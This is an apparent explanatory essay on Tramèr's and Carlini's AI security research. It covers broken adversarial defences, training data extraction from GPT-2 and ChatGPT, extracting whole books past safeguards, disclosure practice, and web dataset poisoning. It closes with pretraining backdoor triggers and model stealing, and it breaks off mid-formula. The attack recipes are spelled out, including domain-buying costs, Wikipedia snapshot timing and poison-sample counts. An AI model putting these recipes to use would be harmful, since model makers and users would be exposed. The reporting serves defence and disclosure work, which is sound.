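# SPY Lab's work with Nicholas Carlini and Google DeepMind on AI security

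## The researchers, their employers and their first joint work

Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, leads the SPY Lab, which studies the security and privacy of machine learning. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, worked at Google from 2018 to 2025 and then moved to Anthropic. Since 2019 the two have written more than forty papers together, many with other Google researchers. Most describe attacks that make an AI system misbehave or reveal its training data or part of its own workings. Some of the attacks worked on commercial systems, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, so the researchers had to decide whom to tell before they published. Several of those who worked on the ChatGPT attack were employed by a competitor of OpenAI.

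### What they attack

The attacks are easiest to distinguish by following a model from training to use. A large model learns from text or images that its makers collect, much of it from the open web. Anyone who can alter some of this data can try *data poisoning*, which means changing it so that the trained model misbehaves, for example by confusing one person's face with another's.

A *production model* is a trained model that a company serves to paying users or the public. The company usually keeps the model's weights (the numbers set by training, often billions of them) secret. An outsider can only send queries and read the answers, but quite a lot can leak that way. In *training data extraction*, an attacker without access to the training set gets the model to output text or images from it. *Extractable memorization* is the training data that such an outsider can make the model reproduce,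 though the model may well have memorized more than anyone knows how to extract.

In *model stealing*, an attacker queries a model to recover its weights or to build a copy that behaves the same way. Tramèr and Carlini had worked on this separately. Tramèr was first author of a 2016 paper on stealing models through the interfaces that companies sell access to. In 2020, Carlini and two colleagues used only queries to copy neural networks layer by layer, matching the original parameters to about 30 bits of precision.

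*Prompt injection* is an attack on AI agents that read emails, web pages and files for a user. The attacker hides an instruction in that material, such as an instruction in an email to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the agent follows it against the user's wishes.

### Two careers

Tramèr studied for a PhD at Stanford from 2016 to 2021 under the cryptographer Dan Boneh. Tramèr's CV lists a software engineering internship at Google in the summer of 2018. It also lists a visiting faculty post in Zurich in 2021 and 2022 at Google Brain, then one of the company's two main AI research groups, where the Google researcher Andreas Terzis was the host. ETH Zurich made Tramèr an assistant professor in 2022, and the SPY Lab grew out of that appointment.

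Carlini finished a PhD at Berkeley in 2018 and went straight to Google Brain (Carlini, 2025, *Career Update*). Google merged Brain into DeepMind in 2023, which made Google DeepMind Carlini's employer without a change of job. Carlini moved to Anthropic in March 2025. Throughout, Carlini has specialised in breaking systems. This work has won three best paper awards at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, two of them for papers written with Tramèr.

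Carlini was a Google employee for nearly the whole period in which the best-known attacks appeared. Tramèr spent about a year of that period on Google's premises.

### Thirteen defences

The first paper with both names on it was a workshop paper in May 2019. The one that set out their way of working came in February 2020, while Tramèr was still a student, and it dealt with adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that an attacker has changed very slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. For an image $x$ with true label $y$ and a classifier $f$, the attacker wants an $x'$ such that $\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon$ but $f(x') \ne y$, where $\epsilon$ is a small budget for changes. The standard way to find one is to repeat this step:

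$$x_{i+1} = \text{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \text{normalize}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big)$$

Here $L$ is a loss function, which measures how wrong the classifier is. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which a small change to the image increases the loss fastest, $\alpha$ is the step size, and Proj moves the image back inside the budget.

Researchers had proposed many defences against this, and other researchers kept breaking them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argued that any new defence needs to be tested against an *adaptive attack*, which is constructed after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. The attack must stay within the threat model (the agreed list of what an attacker may know and do). If the defenders then change the defence, the attacker may adapt the attack to the new version.

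People took the advice and began testing their defences against adaptive attacks. Almost no defence had been tested this way in 2017, but about a third had in 2018 and nearly all had by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got around all thirteen defences they took from three leading conferences, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS.

One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, looked strong but gave almost no protection. In each layer of the network, it keeps only the *k* largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which activations are kept, so the loss jumps and its gradient gives an attacker no useful direction. The defence's inventors had run gradient attacks for 20 to 40 steps and reported that their best version still classified 50% of images correctly under attack. Tramèr and colleagues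 plotted the loss around ordinary images and saw small plateaus separated by cliffs. They then estimated the slope over a wider area by averaging gradients over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of each image. Following that slope for 100 steps cut accuracy to 0.16%, which showed that the defence had only made adversarial inputs harder to find with ordinary gradient attacks.

Another defence added random noise to each image and rejected those whose class scores shifted too much. It was supposed to catch 71.4% of attacks. Its reasoning was sound for the attacks its inventors had tried, which tend to produce images that are either suspiciously close to a decision boundary or classified with suspiciously high confidence. The new attack picked an ordinary image from another class and altered the target image until its scores matched those of the ordinary one. That cut detection to 17%, or 10%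 for a more elaborate version of the defence. Once the attack also accounted for the noise, detection fell to zero.

Not all thirteen defences collapsed like this. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected to fail against asymmetrical adversarial training, because its inventors seemed to have done everything right, including designing an adaptive attack of their own. But that attack had a flawed objective. The defence had one detector per class, and the inventors' attack was designed to fool all the wrong-class detectors at once, when fooling one was enough. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11% in one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% in another. They do not claim that the ideas behind the thirteen defences were worthless.

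Testing a defence takes someone who is trying to break it, because a claim of robustness covers every possible change within the budget, while a test covers only the changes that some attack happened to find. When an attack fails, there may be no bad input, or the search may have been poor, and the accuracy figure is the same in both cases. Reusing an attack that broke an earlier defence doesn't settle which. Tramèr and colleagues state an informal theorem that, for any given attack, one can build a defence that stops it and still isn't robust. So somebody has to study the particular defence, guess where it is weakest and attack it there. The inventors can do this themselves in principle, and most of the thirteen teams had tried. Tramèr and colleagues attribute their failure to method, since the better attacks used only well-known techniques. I suspect motive matters too, because it is hard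 to keep attacking your own idea once the numbers look good.

The team chose the thirteen defences for variety, so the results don't give a failure rate for the whole field. But it reported on every defence it had picked at the start, so it did not select only those that broke. The team also concluded that no automated tool can do this work. That was fair about AutoAttack, the best such tool of 2020, which only partly broke two defences that the team broke completely. The conclusion is now out of date, because by 2025 Carlini, Tramèr and three coauthors had built a benchmark for AI agents that try to break such defences on their own.

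Before publishing, the team wrote to the inventors of all thirteen defences and offered code or examples. Twelve of the thirteen groups replied and confirmed the results. This was a mild form of *coordinated disclosure* (or responsible disclosure), in which the finder of a flaw privately tells those affected and gives them time, often 90 days, to fix it before publishing the details. If a popular home router accepted any password, for example, announcing the flaw at once would alert burglars at the same time as owners, so the finder would wait until the manufacturer had sent out an update. Many parties can be involved. UC San Diego's *PhD Student Earns Prestigious Google Fellowship in Security* mentions a 2024 case in which more than 90 vendors took part and issued security bulletins.

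In 2020 the timing of publication mattered little, because the team knew of no deployed system that relied on any of the thirteen defences. It mattered more once the researchers began attacking products.

### How large the partnership became

Tramèr's CV lists 68 conference papers, the latest for a conference in April 2026. Carlini coauthored 34 of them, including 33 of the 54 from the adaptive-attacks paper (number 15) onward. The two also share four workshop papers and four manuscripts, for a total of 42 joint papers. The *Florian Tramèr* page on dblp, an independent index of computer science papers, lists one more joint paper, from 2024, that is not on the CV.

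Five of the 34 papers appeared in 2020 and 2021, before SPY Lab existed. Carlini co-wrote 29 of the 47 papers from 2022 onwards, so the proportion has hardly changed.

The table lists ten other people who matter for the cases that follow and counts their conference papers with Tramèr, again out of 68. CaMeL, which appears in several rows, is a 2025 defence against prompt injection.

| Researcher | Papers | Part in the work |
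|---|---|---|
| Matthew Jagielski (Google) | 17 | Worked on data extraction, web poisoning and model stealing |
| Milad Nasr (Google) | 13 | Joint first author of the paper on extracting ChatGPT's training data |
| Katherine Lee (Google) | 11 | Worked on memorization; last author of the ChatGPT paper |
| Christopher Choquette-Choo (Google) | 8 | Worked on the ChatGPT and web poisoning papers |
| Andreas Terzis (Google) | 5 | Tramèr's host at Google; worked on web poisoning and CaMeL |
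| Jamie Hayes (Google) | 3 | Worked on extracting images from image generators, and on CaMeL |
| Ilia Shumailov (Google) | 1 | Second author of CaMeL |
| Edoardo Debenedetti (SPY Lab) | 9 | First author of CaMeL |
| Javier Rando (SPY Lab) | 8 | Joint first author of the ChatGPT paper, with Nasr |
| Daniel Paleka (SPY Lab) | 5 | Worked on web poisoning and model stealing |

Author lists are a rough guide to who did what, and several of these papers simply list their authors alphabetically.

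### Grants, gifts and a company

According to the acknowledgements of the 2020 paper, Google supported Carlini, and Tramèr had funding from the Swiss National Science Foundation, the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy.

Public and charitable money remained important after the move to Zurich. The CV lists a project grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation in 2023, and funding from Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy, FAR AI, the AI Safety Fund, Lightspeed and the Foresight Institute in 2024.

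Companies also funded Tramèr's research. Google Research's *Research Scholar Program recipients* lists him in 2024 for a project on adaptive privacy attacks against machine learning models. Google pays these awards to the university as unrestricted gifts of up to $60,000, according to the University of Illinois' *Four CS professors named 2024 Google Research Scholars* (2024). Tramèr also received an Amazon Research Award in 2024, which provides unrestricted funds and credits for Amazon's cloud services, according to Amazon Science's *105 Amazon Research Awards recipients announced*. Google Research's *Google Academic Research Award Program recipients* lists another grant, missing from the CV, for a project on the ability of language models to infringe privacy. It was part of a 2025 round in which Google funded 56 projects.

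The CV gives no amounts, so the share of the lab's budget that came from companies is unclear. The 2024 gifts did not start the collaboration, since Tramèr and Carlini had already been publishing together for five years. Google's larger contribution was probably its researchers' working time.

Tramèr co-founded Invariant Labs in 2024 as a spin-off from ETH Zurich. The company built tools that monitor AI agents and enforce security rules on them. In the same year, Tramèr helped create AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures how well agents and their defences withstand prompt injection, so he was helping to set a test for the kind of defence his company made. Debenedetti was AgentDojo's first author, and two of Tramèr's partners in the company, Marc Fischer and Luca Beurer-Kellner, were coauthors. The software security firm Snyk (2025) announced in June 2025 that it had bought Invariant Labs.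 Neither side disclosed the price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025).

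## Training data extracted from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-2 had memorized some passages of its training text verbatim, including real people's contact details, and that an outsider could extract them. OpenAI had released GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, in 2019. Most machine learning researchers in 2020 thought that a large language model remembered almost none of its training text word for word, because they associated memorization with overfitting, in which a model does much better on its training text than on new text. GPT-2 hardly overfitted, since its loss was only about 10% lower on the training text, but that figure is an average and doesn't rule out memorization of individual passages.

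### Six hundred passages from GPT-2

The attack generates a large amount of text and then picks out the parts that look memorized. The team generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, each 256 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The model wrote a third of the samples without a prompt, and another third without a prompt but with extra randomness in the first 20 tokens to get more variety. For the rest, it continued five to ten tokens taken from random web pages, and this method worked best.

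A model finds memorized text easy to predict, so the obvious way to rank the samples is by perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the sample, and $p_i$ is the probability the model assigns to token $i$ given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Low perplexity turned out to be a poor guide to memorized text, because GPT-2 also assigns high probability to dull text, such as one sentence repeated many times. The team therefore compared GPT-2's perplexity with a second score, such as one from a smaller version of GPT-2 or from the file compressor zlib. Repetitive text compresses well, so the zlib score helps identify it. If GPT-2 easily predicts a random-looking string that zlib can hardly compress, the string very likely comes from the training data.

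The team took 100 samples from each of the 18 combinations of three generation methods and six ranking methods, and searched for all 1,800 on Google by hand. OpenAI then checked the likely matches against GPT-2's training set and confirmed 604 passages. Of the 100 samples prompted with web-page openings and ranked with zlib, 67 were confirmed, compared with 9 of the 100 generated without a prompt and ranked by perplexity alone.

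Most of the 604 passages were things like news headlines, error logs, licences and forum posts. But 32 contained contact information, and one had the usernames of six people from a chat that appeared in a single training document. The team also extended one snippet of code into a complete file of 1,450 lines. Larger models memorized more. One training document listed Reddit links, some of them many times, and the full GPT-2 reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest version reproduced none of the links.

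GPT-2 was a convenient target because OpenAI had published the model and trained it on text from public web pages, so the attack exposed little that wasn't already online. OpenAI had never released the dataset, which kept the researchers from accidentally tuning their attack to it but meant they needed OpenAI to confirm the results.

Two of the twelve authors, Ariel Herbert-Voss and Tom Brown, worked at OpenAI. Both helped propose the research question and define what the attacker could do. Herbert-Voss also wrote code with Tramèr and Carlini to generate the samples and verify them, and Brown advised on language models. OpenAI therefore knew about the attack long before publication. The team got permission from the person whose details it used as its main example, but still masked those details. It admitted that it couldn't warn everyone who was training a large model.

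### What Google's lawyers changed

This paper ran into trouble at Google, Carlini's employer. In mid-2020 Google had introduced a "sensitive topics" review, which required researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before they took up certain subjects. In December, the Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin described a paper over which researchers and reviewers had exchanged more than 100 emails. The researchers had found that AI could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text, including a page from a Harry Potter novel. A draft explained how this might infringe copyright or violate European privacy law. The researchers removed the discussion of legal risks after the review, and Google published the paper.

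On 8 February 2021, Carlini emailed hundreds of colleagues, calling company lawyers' edits to a paper "deeply insidious". Silicon UK's *Google To Change Review Process Of Scientist Work* identified the paper as the GPT-2 study. According to Reuters' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*, Carlini wrote that when a company lawyer makes academics sound nicer, "this is very much Big Brother stepping in". Carlini also wrote that the lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". They had also required the authors to delete references to Google technology, the words "breach" and "sensitive", and the finding that AI leaked copyrighted content.

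Google denied that its lawyers had tried to control the paper's tone. It told Reuters that it had no issue with the topics, but that the paper used some legal terms inaccurately and so needed a thorough edit.

That explanation fits some of the edits better than others. "Breach" has a legal meaning, and so does a claim that a model has leaked copyrighted text, but "concerns" doesn't. The lawyers also didn't manage to remove such words everywhere. *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*, Carlini's post on Google's research blog on 15 December 2020, uses both "concern" and "sensitive" but never mentions copyright. By June 2021, the paper contained a reference to Gmail's autocomplete model and the phrase "the dangers of memorization", which had either been restored or never been removed. Cutting the copyright finding probably mattered more than softening the words, because courts would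 soon want that result.

Google's research managers promised clearer rules by mid-2021 and said that most papers would need no extra vetting. Paper approval was still one of Carlini's complaints when he left the company in 2025.

### A larger search

The GPT-2 attack verifiably extracted only about 0.00001% of the model's training data, while other studies suggested that language models memorized roughly 1% of theirs. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) set out to explain this gap, which comes partly from two different definitions of memorization.

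Suppose the training set $\mathbb{X}$ contains a passage $[p \,\|\, x]$, which is text $p$ followed by text $x$, and let $\text{Gen}(p)$ be the model's output when prompted with $p$. The model has *discoverably memorized* $x$ if $\text{Gen}(p) = x$. Only someone who already has the training data can run this test. The model has *extractably memorized* $x$ if an attacker without access to $\mathbb{X}$ can find any prompt that makes the model output $x$. The 1% figure came from the test for discoverable memorization, and the 0.00001% figure came from an actual attack.

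So either the attackers' prompts were bad, or the models had been leaking a lot of training data and nobody had been able to check. To find out which, Nasr and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 attack on nine models with public training sets, using short snippets of Wikipedia as prompts. They generated a billion tokens from each model and counted a success only when at least 50 consecutive tokens matched the training set exactly. They chose 50 after comparing a web dataset with news articles written later. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to be safe.

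Every model leaked at least hundreds of thousands of distinct 50-token strings. For one of them, GPT-Neo 6B, the team generated several hundred billion tokens and compared the results with a list of 5,010 passages that the model had discoverably memorized. The attack recovered 1,799 of these passages, plus 618 others that the test for discoverable memorization had missed. The old attack had been working much better than anyone could show, and the main obstacle to measuring its success had been the need to check outputs by hand.

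OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training data secret, so the team needed a substitute. It merged four public collections of training text, mostly from the web, into a nine-terabyte dataset. It then built a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of what follows, so a computer can look up a string like a word in a dictionary. The index took up 45 terabytes, so the team had to split it into 32 pieces that would each fit into memory. The work took three weeks on one large machine.

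A long, unusual string that appears in both ChatGPT's output and this nine-terabyte dataset almost certainly comes from ChatGPT's training data. But many memorized strings aren't in the dataset. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 of them online, but only 70 of those outputs matched the dataset.

### What ChatGPT had memorized

At first, ChatGPT appeared to reveal very little of its training data. When the team adapted the earlier attack to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that then ran ChatGPT, only 0.02% of the output tokens belonged to memorized sequences, compared with 0.85% for a related OpenAI model without the chat training.

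Then Milad Nasr noticed that an odd request could make ChatGPT drop its chat style and produce text that resembled raw web pages. Some of this text was an exact copy of training data. For about $200 in queries, the team extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages. The longest, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long. The researchers also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information such as phone numbers and email addresses, and 16.9% contained memorized examples.

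Nasr and colleagues reported that the attack made ChatGPT emit training data 150 times as often as when it behaved normally. Their baseline was the model's output under the older attack, which had failed to stop it from responding in its chat style. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often ordinary users came across memorized text.

The team also estimated that an attacker who spent more money could extract about a gigabyte of training data. This estimate is much less certain than the figure of 10,000 passages, because it assumes that ChatGPT would keep leaking new text the way GPT-Neo 6B did. A statistical estimate from the ChatGPT data alone gave a lower bound of 1.5 million 50-token sequences, which the researchers thought was far too low.

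A further experiment showed why standard tests had missed the problem. The team took the 1,000 longest passages it had extracted and gave ChatGPT the real text leading up to the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of the passages correctly, while the related model without chat training completed 75%. Chat training had hidden the memorized text without removing it from the weights, so an auditor who tested only the finished product would have concluded that it was safe. As with the thirteen broken defences, the failure of a known attack was little evidence that a new one would fail.

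### Ninety days for OpenAI

According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the team's account for general readers, Nasr noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on something else. The team didn't understand what it had found until 31 July, when it matched some of the output to a public training set. It sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on 30 August, discussed the attack with the company, and published on 28 November, 90 days after sending the draft. It also sent drafts to the makers of the public models in the study.

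Seven of the ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, and this time none worked at OpenAI. OpenAI had helped to check the GPT-2 results, but now it received a private warning and a deadline from a competitor's employees. The rivalry doesn't seem to have prevented cooperation, since the researchers thanked OpenAI for working with them on the fix. Keeping quiet for longer might not have achieved much, because other people had noticed the same odd behaviour in early August and posted about it on Twitter, though they didn't realise that the text was training data.

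By the time of publication, OpenAI had blocked the request in ChatGPT. When a 404 Media reporter tried it for *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, ChatGPT refused. The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* reports that a version of the model on Microsoft's cloud still broke off into random text, but the writer couldn't confirm that the text was training data. The same model no longer leaked text through OpenAI's own interface.

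The researchers raised the main objection to this kind of fix, using a distinction from computer security. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a system, and an *exploit* is a particular way of using that flaw to attack the system. OpenAI could stop the exploit by filtering out one sort of request, but this would not fix the vulnerability, which was that the model had memorized a lot of text and users could push it out of its chat behaviour.

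*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando et al., 2025), the conference version of the paper, later provided evidence for this. It added Javier Rando of SPY Lab as an author and a second attack, which used fine-tuning to undo the chat training and extract memorized text. Fine-tuning is extra training that OpenAI lets customers give a model on their own examples. A filter on the original request would not have stopped this attack.

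### In court

Lawyers on both sides of copyright cases have cited these studies. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (March 2025), Carlini complained that the lawyers often drew the wrong conclusions. The papers show that models sometimes output training data, so a company can't truthfully claim that its model never does. They don't measure how often this happens in normal use or establish whether a model has copied a particular plaintiff's work.

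Carlini designed the studies to measure privacy. Attackers want data such as credit card numbers and medical records more than poems, so the researchers looked for personal information. They tried to provoke the worst behaviour they could and counted only memorization they could prove. They found about 600 memorized passages from GPT-2 after checking only 1,800 candidates, so the result doesn't show that the model memorized only 600 examples out of billions. ChatGPT leaked far more, but almost all of it was boilerplate that appears on many websites. These findings are enough to warn a hospital against training a model on patient records, but they are much less useful to a novelist.

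Carlini gave a similar example from a 2023 study of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In one legal filing, lawyers argued that the researchers had generated 175 million images and found only 109 copies. But the researchers had tested 350,000 captions 500 times each as part of their method for spotting memorized images. The right comparison was 109 out of 350,000, and even that came from a search for private photographs. On the other side, Getty Images cited the study in its own case, although none of the copies the researchers found were Getty's. Carlini advised lawyers to collect evidence about the model and the works in dispute.

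This advice is in some tension with the 2021 email, in which Carlini objected to losing the finding on copyrighted text. But a researcher can report that a model reproduced a page of a novel and still leave the legal consequences to a court.

### Whole books

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., January 2026) presented evidence much closer to what copyright lawyers want. Neither Tramèr nor Carlini took part, but A. Feder Cooper had also coauthored the ChatGPT study. In the two US cases on AI training that courts had decided by then, both judges had noted that the plaintiffs lacked compelling evidence of substantial copying in the models' outputs.

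The team gave each of four models a short passage from the start of a book and asked it to continue. Two models continued the text at once. For the other two, the researchers first had to get past the safeguards by trying many variations of the request. They then measured how much of the book appeared in the output in long, nearly word-for-word stretches. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

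| Model | Company | Share of the book extracted | Had to get past safeguards | Acknowledged the researchers' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 95.8% | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 76.8% | No | Yes |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 70.3% | No | None reported |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 4.0% | Yes | Yes |

These are single runs with different settings for each model, so they can't be used to rank the companies. The book was also unusually easy to extract. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, mostly ones that an earlier study had found heavily memorized in another model. Most attempts recovered 10% or less, but they got almost the entire text of two of the books from Claude. In 2020, a single page of Harry Potter was among the findings that caused trouble in Google's review, and five years later outsiders could get most of the novel from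 Google's own model just by asking.

The researchers notified all four companies on 9 September 2025 and gave them 90 days. In late November they noticed that Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat app, but they didn't attribute this to their warning. When the period ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

A 90-day deadline suits flaws that a company can fix with an update. For memorization, it mostly gives companies time to make extraction harder. They can train a model to refuse such requests or filter its answers, but the book remains in the weights, and removing it reliably would probably require training a new model.

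### A common system for reports

Ahmed and colleagues had to contact four companies separately about one kind of flaw. In March 2025, 34 authors, including Carlini, had proposed a common system for such reports in the paper "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough". Shayne Longpre, a PhD candidate at MIT, led the work. Longpre and Appel (2025) explained in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one AI system often exists in others, but researchers tend to tell only one company, or nobody.

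The group wanted researchers to fill in a standard form describing the flaw and how to reproduce it. A coordination centre would then pass the report to every company affected and, after a delay, to the public. The group also asked AI companies to pay rewards for reports and to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. The promise matters because many companies' terms of use forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, and these bans can cover much of the work in an extraction study.

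*Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, an MIT Media Lab page that carries part of a WIRED report, noted that some of the proposal's authors had found the ChatGPT flaw in GPT-3.5. Longpre and Appel's summary doesn't mention the case. It is an awkward example of the problem they describe, because the researchers reached OpenAI without difficulty and also warned the makers of other models. Researchers without Google DeepMind's backing may find that harder.

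Progress since then has been slow. In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI, which can send one report to several organisations, but at launch only a few had agreed to receive them (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued that researchers who get past a model's safeguards still have no safe and reliable way to tell the company (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*).

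## Poisoned web datasets and a stolen model layer

Tramèr and Carlini had a harder job disclosing vulnerabilities in public datasets, because the maintainers can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. By comparison, the researchers who extracted training data from ChatGPT had one main company to warn.

Most earlier research on data poisoning studied the effects of an attack, assuming that the attacker could already change the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker could get bad data into a large dataset, and found two ways that an outsider with little money could use.

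### Buying expired domains

The maintainers of many large image datasets publish a list of web addresses with captions instead of the images themselves, which would be expensive to store and might infringe copyright. People who want to train a model download the pictures from those addresses. The picture at an address can change after the list is published. If the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, somebody else can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. The team called this split-view poisoning, because the downloader gets a different picture from the one the maintainer saw.

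One of the datasets, LAION-400M, lists 408 million images. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of it, or about 40,000 images, by buying domains for less than $60 a year. For $1,000, the attacker would get at least 0.05%, or about 200,000 images. The price is low because one domain may host many of the listed images, and an attacker would start with the domains that offer the most images per dollar.

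To see what such an attacker could do, the team replaced 1,000 pictures in a local copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. An attacker who buys a domain can't change the captions, so the team looked for captions that already contained the label it wanted. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsuitable for work, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

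A thousand images is only a fortieth of what $60 buys, but the attacks needed images with the right captions, and the researchers budgeted up to $1,000 for the domains that hosted them. A working attack might therefore cost more than the $60 needed to get into the dataset.

The attack affects only people who download the pictures after the domain has changed hands. To see whether anyone still did, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged requests from August 2022. It excluded visitors who requested only a few of the listed pictures, since they were probably ordinary web crawlers, and still counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The team's server returned only error messages, so nobody received bad data. The team also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack. The only domain that showed those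 signs belonged to a speculator who was using it to show adverts.

### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site, so people who want its text for training use official snapshots, which come out twice a month. Editors undo about half of all vandalism within five minutes. But in an attack the team called frontrunning, an attacker changes an article just before the snapshot reaches it, and the change stays in every dataset that uses that snapshot, even if an editor soon removes it from the site.

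The timing is easy to predict. Several programs work through the articles in numerical order, at a speed that hardly varies from one snapshot to the next, and the whole job takes nearly a day. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, announces the starting time $t_0$. The programs will reach article $i$ at about

$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

where the part in brackets is how long they took to reach it last time. If they got to an article five hours into the previous snapshot, they will get to it about five hours into this one.

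An edit must be made before Wikipedia's snapshot is taken, but not so early that an editor may undo it first. Allowing for both risks, the team estimated that 6.5% of well-timed edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in the snapshot. Other editions were often easier to attack, with estimates of up to 25.3%. The team based these figures on Wikipedia's edit history because they thought making test edits would be unethical.

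The 6.5% is the average chance that a single edit succeeds, not the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could realistically poison. Poisoning that share would mean vandalising every article within about a day, which the team expected bans and limits on editing to prevent.

### Why hashes reject good pictures

The team told the maintainers of all ten datasets in the study. It also told Wikimedia, whose researchers acknowledged the problem before publication.

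For the image datasets, it recommended cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents. The maintainer publishes the hash of each original picture, and the download program discards any picture whose hash doesn't match. Maintainers added hashes to six of the ten datasets: Google's Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M, LAION-400M, and three larger collections from the same group as LAION-400M. The researchers also wrote a hash check for img2dataset, the download program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

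Checking hashes stops split-view poisoning completely, but it also discards good data. The recommended hash, SHA-256, changes if even one bit of a file changes, and websites often resize or recompress images. When the team downloaded Conceptual Captions 3M again in 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the 2018 originals. The check would reject the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the surviving images, nearly all of which are presumably harmless. A hash that tolerates small changes wouldn't help much, because an attacker can design a malicious image to match it. The loss of data may help explain why three large datasets released after the paper's first version still lacked hashes.

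For Wikipedia, the team suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day to include editors' corrections. The team didn't report whether Wikimedia adopted either idea.

### How little poison is enough

The danger these tricks pose to language models depends on how much poisoned data an attacker needs. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters from scratch on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then gave them the usual chat training. Carlini and Tramèr helped supervise the work.

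Three of the four attacks survived the chat training. One made the model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a secret trigger phrase, and it still worked when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. Another made the model repeat its prompt, which might hold confidential instructions. The third needed no trigger and made the model state a falsehood or favor one brand of product. The fourth, which used a trigger to try to make the model comply with harmful requests, failed.

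Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of a training dataset. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the dataset they used, so poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would poison about 0.28% of the dataset (they give 0.27%). But this calculation assumes that the attacker edits every article, and 0.1% of a trillion-token dataset is a billion poisoned tokens.

A year later, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute ran the study jointly, and Carlini, by then at Anthropic, was a senior adviser. The team trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, giving the larger ones proportionally more text, and tried to plant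 a trigger in each that would make it produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 for every size of model. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Poisoning 0.001% of that text, the share from the earlier study, would have taken 2.6 million tokens.

This makes the Wikipedia attack look far more practical. If 6.5% of edits get through, an attacker would need to make about 3,850 edits to get 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot. But gibberish is mostly a nuisance, and it may be easier to teach than more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues also tested a trigger that switched a model from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines whether poisoned web text can make a finished AI agent carry out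 a chosen action after all its later training.

### The last layer of a language model

Tramèr and Carlini had each worked on model stealing before, but their methods didn't scale to large language models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) describes the first attack to extract exact information about the weights of a production language model.

Before it picks the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The logits come from the model's last layer, which is a single matrix multiplication:

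$$z = W \cdot g(p)$$

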